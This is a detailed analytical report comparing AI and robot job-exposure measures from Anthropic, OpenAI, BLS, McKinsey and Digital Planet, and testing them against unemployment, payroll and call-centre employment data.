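Anthropic finds that workers in the most exposed occupations earned 47% more on average than unexposed workers just before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The exposed group includes programmers and financial analysts, but also customer service representatives and data-entry keyers. Suppose unexposed workers averaged $40,000, so the exposed group averaged $58,800. If half of the exposed workers were clerks earning $42,000, the other half would have to average $75,600. The clerks would then earn only 5% more than the unexposed workers.

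Digital Planet's projections also lean less toward well-paid jobs than its slogan suggests. The projected losses make up about 6.2% of jobs and 7.5% of wages, so the average lost job pays roughly a fifth more than the average job. The real gap is probably a little wider, because Digital Planet uses median pay for the lost jobs and mean pay for the total. In finance and insurance, it expects losses to fall more on lower-paid roles, such as clerical and data-processing work.

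Percentage losses also draw attention to small, well-paid industries. Digital Planet projects that retail will lose only 3.8% of its jobs, but those 596,000 jobs outnumber the losses in information, the industry with the highest percentage loss. By its figures, the average lost job pays about $47,000 in retail and $110,000 in information.

McKinsey's 70% differs from both results because it covers only occupations that shrink overall. Suppose automation takes over the work of 30 out of 100 analysts, but new business creates work for 35. The occupation grows, so McKinsey would count none of its jobs as declining employment, while Digital Planet would count 30 lost jobs. Ramírez and colleagues expect roughly 60% of growing employment to be in the top two fifths of the pay scale, so McKinsey's figure could leave out many losses in higher-paid occupations.

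McKinsey also includes causes of decline other than AI, such as older automation and broader structural trends. Digital Planet starts from chatbot conversations and reduces its projected losses for physical jobs, in some cases to zero. The safety it finds in low-paid work is therefore partly a result of this assumption.

Richmond gives no pay figures for OpenAI's four groups. The typical high-risk jobs in OpenAI's framework are clerical and telephone work, which puts it closer to McKinsey than the exposure rankings are. Low exposure doesn't always mean low pay, since BLS puts physician assistants and optometrists in its low-exposure category.

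### What robots can do and what they cost

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that exposure to robots falls more heavily on men and on people with less education and lower pay, while exposure to language models falls more heavily on women and on people with more education and higher pay. Whether AI appears to threaten well-paid or low-paid work therefore depends on which technology is studied.

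The robot index, published on September 30, rates how well today's robots can perform job tasks. It defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. 최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, an article on the South Korean news site iNews24, that physical tasks take up 46% of working time and that robots can do 74% of that work, or 34% of all hours.

Robots can do most of this work only in limited settings. Anthropic distinguishes places designed for robots, such as assembly lines, from fairly orderly ones like warehouses and unpredictable ones like roads. A robot may be able to do a task in a factory but fail at it in a customer's kitchen.

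The 34% is much higher than McKinsey's estimate that robots could do 13% of work hours. Part of the gap arises because the two publishers classify work differently, with McKinsey counting only 35% of hours as physical. Much of the rest may arise because Anthropic counts tasks that robots can do only in favorable settings. McKinsey's estimate also describes technology as of 2024.

Cost limits robots much more than ability does. Robots are cost-competitive with people for just 0.3% of job tasks. 최 reports that packing is one of the few occupations where they can compete, and that they can do 97% of its tasks. In welding, a robot with a camera and AI can make the weld, but also automating the surrounding work, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a human welder.

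Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. That implies a total drop of about 70%. If prices fell by 10% a year instead, the same drop would take less than 12 years. The 40-year estimate is therefore a reasonable extrapolation but a poor basis for long-term planning, especially if AI makes robots easier to build and program.

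Robots' abilities have improved slowly too. Each year, they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, the share of physical work they can't do would fall from 26% to about 21% in ten years. Cheaper robots would make a bigger difference than more capable ones, at least for a while.

Past automation is a reason to take robot exposure seriously despite the cost. Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs more exposed to robots, though other causes, such as foreign competition in manufacturing, may explain some of this. The 0.3% figure also covers work that people still do, so it probably leaves out many tasks that companies automated as soon as machines became cheaper.

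### Cashiers, truck drivers and warehouse workers

The table shows the published figures closest to these three occupations. Digital Planet's percentages cover whole industries, including office staff. A dash marks a missing value.

| Occupation | Tufts: projected job loss in the industry | McKinsey: broad group | Anthropic: exposure to robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 3.8% (retail) | Retail and sales, shrinking | – |
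| Truck drivers | 2.3% (transportation and warehousing) | Transportation and logistics, shrinking | High (driving jobs) |
| Warehouse workers | 2.3% (transportation and warehousing) | Transportation and logistics, shrinking | High |

Cashiers can lose work to self-checkout machines and online shopping, neither of which needs a language model. OpenAI, Anthropic and BLS could all correctly find that chatbots do little of a cashier's job and still miss a decline in the number of cashiers. McKinsey's method would include that decline but wouldn't show how much of it was due to AI.

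Truck drivers' ranking depends even more on which technology a measure considers. Claude can help a driver with paperwork but can't drive the truck, so observed exposure doesn't cover the main part of the job. Richmond marks truck drivers and cashiers on a chart of exposure and demand but doesn't discuss either in the text. Digital Planet uses ratings to lower its projected losses, including one for operating vehicles, and gives truck drivers as an example of people who do that work. Anthropic counts self-driving vehicles as robots, and driving jobs move close to the top of the ranking when robots are included.

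The case for near-term automation is strongest for warehouse packers, because robots can do nearly all their tasks and can already compete on cost. Yee and colleagues similarly list stockers among the workers whose jobs robots could mostly do. Digital Planet expects transportation and warehousing to lose 2.3% of its jobs and 2.7% of its wages. Because the share of wages is larger, the losses probably fall more on better-paid office staff than on warehouse workers, so the 2.3% figure is of little use for judging the risk to packers or stockers.

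Technical potential alone can be a misleading measure of the risk to manual jobs. Yee and colleagues put cooks in the group that robots could mostly replace, but Nordqvist reports that BLS projects growing demand for cooks through 2035.

### OpenAI's 46% with "less immediate change"

The cost figures support OpenAI's label for the near term. If robots can compete on price for only 0.3% of tasks, most physical jobs are unlikely to disappear within a few years. But OpenAI measures exposure only to language models, so the 46% figure can't be used to identify which of these jobs would be safe from cheaper robots. Richmond acknowledges that progress in robotics could change which jobs need a person, and says workers in this group shouldn't be considered permanently protected.

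If the framework counted robots, truck drivers could move from the group under the least immediate pressure to the group under the most. Their work would count as exposed. If cheaper trucking didn't bring in enough new freight, the last test would be whether the work could continue with much less human involvement. With self-driving trucks it could, unless the law required a person on board.

Other jobs in the 46% are better protected from automation. Axios lists home health aides among the 46%, and their patients may want a person even if a machine could do the lifting. Anthropic finds that today's robots can do little of the work in general repair, even in highly controlled environments. The 46% probably combines jobs that are safe because robots can't do them, because robots cost too much, or because people want a human.

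Richmond's labels for human necessity don't separate these cases well. A home health aide and a truck driver could both get the physical label, although the aide's work also depends on trust and care.

### Who can recover from losing a job

A worker who is less likely to be laid off can have a larger expected loss. Suppose an analyst has a 30% chance of being laid off and would lose four months' pay before finding similar work, while a clerk has a 15% chance and would lose a year's pay. The expected loss is 1.2 months' pay for the analyst and 1.8 months' for the clerk. None of the five publishers' main measures includes how much pay a worker would lose after a layoff, although Digital Planet notes that clerical workers may find it harder to recover.

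Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, published by the Brookings Institution, estimate it for 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the workforce. Their index of "adaptive capacity" combines four things:

- how much workers have in savings and other liquid wealth;
- how well their skills transfer to other jobs, with more weight on growing occupations;
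- how densely populated their local labor markets are;
- how many of them are 55 or older.

Earlier research on layoffs supports these choices. For example, people aged 55 to 64 who lost a job during the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterward than those aged 35 to 44. People without savings also often have to accept a worse job because they can't spend as long looking for a suitable one.

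Manning and colleagues then compare the index with the 2023 task scores, counting software-dependent tasks at half weight. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million workers, 86% of them women, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity, mostly clerical and administrative jobs. The largest of these occupations are office clerks (2.5 million workers) and secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million).

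These results support McKinsey's concern about office support even if Digital Planet is right that programmers are more likely to lose their jobs. A laid-off clerk has less money to live on during a job search than a laid-off programmer, and much of the growth McKinsey expects is in better-paid occupations that require more skills. Digital Planet's total for lost income gives the opposite impression because it counts a $120,000 job three times as heavily as a $40,000 one, regardless of the workers' savings.

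The choice of measure also changes which places appear to need help. Digital Planet expects the largest percentage losses among big cities in San Jose, but Manning and colleagues find that exposed workers there are unusually well placed to adapt. Exposed workers with low capacity to adapt make up a larger share of employment in college towns and in smaller state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky, which have many administrative jobs.

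The index has limits that matter especially for clerks. It relies mostly on evidence from local layoffs, after which workers could look for similar jobs elsewhere. If AI reduced demand for secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks at once, many of the jobs they would normally move to might disappear too. Software developers could have the same problem if AI took over related technical jobs, and their savings would only support them for a while. The index also gives every worker in an occupation the same score, although a 30-year-old office clerk in Chicago probably has better prospects than a 60-year-old one in a small town.

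Drivers and packers are unlikely to be among the 6.1 million workers, because the count includes only occupations with high exposure to language models. Manning and colleagues find that workers in less exposed jobs generally have less capacity to adapt. If robots became cheap enough to replace physical workers, many of them could therefore have more trouble recovering than the office workers who now look most at risk.

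Workers can also lose pay while keeping their jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used Anthropic's usage data to compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners had no significant decline.

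This is some evidence that lower-paid workers do worse even within the exposed group. But few service occupations have much recorded Claude use, so the 24.3% probably comes from a small number of them. An effect that large within two years is also hard to believe. Edlich and Slok conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages, but pay growth in these occupations may also have slowed for other reasons, such as the end of the unusually strong demand for lower-paid workers after the pandemic.

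## What employment data show so far

No measure has yet clearly identified occupations that lost jobs because of AI. Unemployment has risen less in the three groups that OpenAI considers highly exposed than in the fourth group, and Anthropic finds no clear rise among the most exposed workers. The strongest evidence of an effect is that employers now hire people in their early twenties less often for exposed jobs. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

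Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have tested their own measures against employment data. BLS published its categories in August 2026, too recently for a useful test. Digital Planet's projection covers the next two to five years and McKinsey's runs to 2035, so nobody can check either one yet.

### Unemployment in OpenAI's four groups

Richmond used the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS) to compare OpenAI's four groups between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026.

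| Group | Early 2024 | Early 2026 | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 3.3% | 3.6% | +0.3 | +9% |
| Reorganize | 2.9% | 3.2% | +0.3 | +10% |
| Grow with AI | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 | +9% |
| Less immediate change | 4.5% | 5.1% | +0.6 | +13% |

Unemployment rose twice as much in the group that should face the least pressure from AI as in the high-risk group. This looks bad for the framework but doesn't refute it. Richmond presents the groups as a guide to where pressure may appear first. By his figures, ChatGPT use in high-risk jobs had reached only about a quarter of its potential by late 2025, so any effect on unemployment may still have been small.

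Unemployment among manual workers also depends heavily on factors other than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. A weak construction market could therefore raise unemployment in the fourth group and hide a smaller effect of AI in the others.

The test doesn't support the framework either. OpenAI's main addition to exposure scores is to separate exposed jobs that could grow from those that could disappear, but unemployment rose by the same 0.3 percentage points in both groups.

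A steady loss of jobs can also have little effect on unemployment rates. Suppose AI eliminates 270,000 jobs a year, or 1% of the 27 million high-risk jobs, and each displaced worker finds another job after three months. About 67,500 of them would be unemployed at any given time, adding only 0.25 percentage points to the group's rate. Anyone who took a job in another group and then lost it would count toward that group's unemployment instead.

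### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic also used the CPS, but compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% with none. It measured how the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The exposed group's rate rose slightly relative to the unexposed group's, but the change could easily be due to chance.

The test can detect an increase in the exposed group's unemployment relative to the comparison group only if it is about 1 percentage point or more. The exposed group's unemployment rate is about 3%, so a rise to 3.5% could go unnoticed. The test would detect what Anthropic calls a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which the rate doubled to 6%. It therefore gives good evidence against a sudden collapse in exposed jobs but little evidence against a slow decline. It would also miss any effect that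 raised unemployment equally in both groups.

OpenAI's results are also hard to interpret because its groups differ by only 0.3 points, which is below a 1-point detection limit. The two companies compare different groups and periods, but they use the same survey.

Unemployment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations has stayed flat. But the CPS assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, and many young people looking for work have never had one. A graduate who can't find a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Others return to school or stop looking, so they don't count as unemployed at all.

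Anthropic looked at how often young people start new jobs. Each month, about 2% start a job in an occupation not exposed to AI, and this rate has stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, the rate for these occupations has been 14% lower than in 2022, though this result is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such decline.

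Some of the young people who didn't start exposed jobs may have stayed with their employer, taken different work or gone back to school. Survey respondents also sometimes report job changes incorrectly. So the 14% is weak evidence by itself, though it matches other researchers' findings from payroll records.

In its third test, Anthropic compared observed exposure with BLS projections and found that each additional 10 points of exposure went with 0.6 points less projected growth. That relationship is too weak to be much help in judging a particular occupation. Customer service representatives and data-entry keyers have almost the same observed exposure, yet in its newer projections BLS expects customer service to lose 5.3% of its jobs and data entry 25.5%.

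Even a close match with BLS projections would be weak evidence that a measure correctly identifies the jobs AI puts at risk. BLS starts from past trends, and many clerical jobs were disappearing long before ChatGPT. A measure that gives clerical jobs high scores would therefore partly match the projections even if AI never replaced any clerks.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended their study of these records to June 2026. They follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They divide occupations into fifths by their main exposure measure, GPT-4's version of the 2023 task scores, with software-dependent tasks at half weight.

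Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The study's headline is that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110, which is a 19% difference relative to 110. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

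Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the employment gap for young workers has grown since July 2025, when it was 15%. They find no comparable gap among experienced workers. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Total employment may look healthier in these records than it is, because the sample includes only firms that existed throughout the period. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that gives a worse picture of white-collar work. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, white-collar employment is 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic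 trend, though higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

Both studies attribute the weakness mainly to reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that since 2022, young workers in the most exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose those jobs, but employers also hire fewer young workers into them. An occupation can shrink this way without layoffs. If 100 of its 1,000 workers leave in a year and employers hire only 80 replacements, employment falls by 2%. The 20 people who would otherwise have been hired may never appear in the occupation's unemployment figures.

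Layoffs may still play some part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from unemployment claims in California that layoff rates are higher among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

The new version also quantifies the study's earlier finding that employment fell mainly where AI automates work. The researchers used Anthropic's data to compare automated, augmentative and total use in a single regression. For the youngest workers, only automated use was clearly associated with falling employment. Employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automated use, which is roughly the typical difference between an occupation and the average.

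This finding supports Anthropic's decision to give automated use more weight than augmentative use. It also suggests that even half weight for augmentative use may be too much when predicting entry-level jobs, although the study measures shares of conversations, while Anthropic's measure uses shares of working time.

The researchers also repeated the main analysis with five other exposure measures, including two that BLS uses, one by Felten and colleagues and one by Microsoft. With each measure, young workers' employment fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The results are too similar to show which measure works best.

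### Other possible causes

Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates when the payroll study first appeared in 2025. This is plausible because rates started to rise in March 2022, only months before ChatGPT's release. Exposed and unexposed occupations also differ in ways such as how many of their workers have degrees or work from home.

The table shows how much these differences matter. Its estimates, from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, compare employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

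| Difference taken into account | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth (percentage points) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | Yes |
| Remote work | 15.2 | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | Weakly |
| All three | 8.0 | No |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But the measure of interest-rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected hiring at software companies or banks.

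Education is a more serious problem because adjusting for it halves the estimate. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared for work, which would reduce hiring in jobs that require degrees even without AI. But AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. It's impossible to tell from the payroll data which explanation is right, so the effect could be anywhere between the two estimates, or smaller if other causes also matter.

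The pandemic also raised employment in exposed jobs. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points until mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that decline only reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came after November 2022, a timing that fits an effect of AI but also fits other changes affecting young workers.

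### How far the payroll results apply to the whole country

ADP's customers in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the US government's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the shortfall for young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the survey, and the survey result could be due to chance.

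The two sources agree about professional, information and financial services, where the shortfall is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows faster growth for young workers in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the responses may explain part of the disagreement. The 19% can't be applied to all young Americans, but the decline in white-collar industries appears in both sources.

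The CPS is more up to date than the American Community Survey, but it has too few young respondents in each occupation to give precise results. Researchers can combine occupations to get larger samples, though this may hide a decline in a few of them.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses Current Population Survey (CPS) data to study the summer of 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but aren't looking for one makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate was not significantly higher than in earlier years either.

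*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that graduates with the most AI-exposed majors do worse. Their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis, also finds evidence that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

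These results can all be correct. The Census paper isolates the most exposed majors, while an average for all graduates includes nurses and teachers. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop still counts as employed. Earnings and the type of first job may therefore show an effect of AI before unemployment does.

### Studies that compare exposure with employment

No study appears to have tested all five publishers' measures against actual changes in employment. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) comes closest to a comparison of several measures, although it covers other countries and only nine broad groups of occupations. It tests whether exposed occupations grow more slowly in countries and years with more AI-related hiring. Its main exposure measure comes from the International Labour Organization, and it repeats the test with four alternatives.

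The relationship was negative with all five exposure measures, as one would expect if AI were replacing workers. But only two of the results were statistically significant by the usual test, and only one by a stricter test. A few countries dominate the data so heavily that it contains about as much information as a sample of five. More exposed groups of occupations had faster employment growth overall, both before and after the spread of generative AI. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer one exposure measure over another.

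An index by Dominski and Lee, described by Lund and colleagues, seems to do much better. It scores occupations using the performance of successive generations of AI. Between late 2022 and early 2025, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a decline in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. The affected occupations also had higher unemployment and shorter hours.

An index that follows AI's progress should have an advantage over scores from 2023, but the size of this effect is hard to believe. It implies that employment growth in two occupations 40 points apart on the index would differ by 22 to 34 percentage points after about two years. In the payroll records, employment in the most exposed fifth grew only about 2 percentage points less than average in more than three years.

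Other researchers, including Edlich and Slok, find no overall effect of AI on employment. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

Averages for exposed occupations may also hide opposite trends. In the Pew Research Center analysis *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) finds that the gap between men's and women's job growth comes largely from workers without a bachelor's degree. In the payroll data, men in the most exposed jobs are more likely than women to do technical work such as software development. If technical jobs grow while clerical jobs shrink, a measure that gives both the same score will show little overall effect.

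### Call centers and the offshoring precedent

Customer service is the best place to look for job losses, because the publishers agree that it is highly exposed. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimates that call center employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after no year-over-year declines from 2009 until then. The decline began in high-income countries, and the latest drop is the steepest so far.

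Before ChatGPT's release, call center employment in middle-income countries grew in line with other white-collar employment. Since then, it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has continued to grow. A general slowdown can't easily explain that difference, so AI is a plausible cause.

Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that overseas call center employment is still growing rapidly. If so, some of the customer service jobs lost in the United States may have gone abroad rather than to AI. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that customer service employment at firms in the ADP data has fallen among young workers but held steady or grown among older workers.

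The offshoring estimates of the 2000s are the closest precedent for today's exposure scores. Anthropic cites Alan Blinder's *How many US jobs might be offshorable?* (2009) as an example. Most of the jobs that those estimates identified as vulnerable kept growing.

Those researchers faced the same problem as the publishers of AI exposure scores. They could judge whether someone abroad was able to do the work, but not whether employers would find it worthwhile to move the work or how demand for it would change.

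The offshoring precedent is only partly reassuring. The jobs might have grown faster without offshoring, and although most grew at a healthy rate, the others may have shrunk. Offshoring also requires employers to find and pay another worker for each job, while one AI system can serve many companies at once. It took about ten years to see that the offshoring estimates were a poor guide to job losses, and ChatGPT has been available for only four years.
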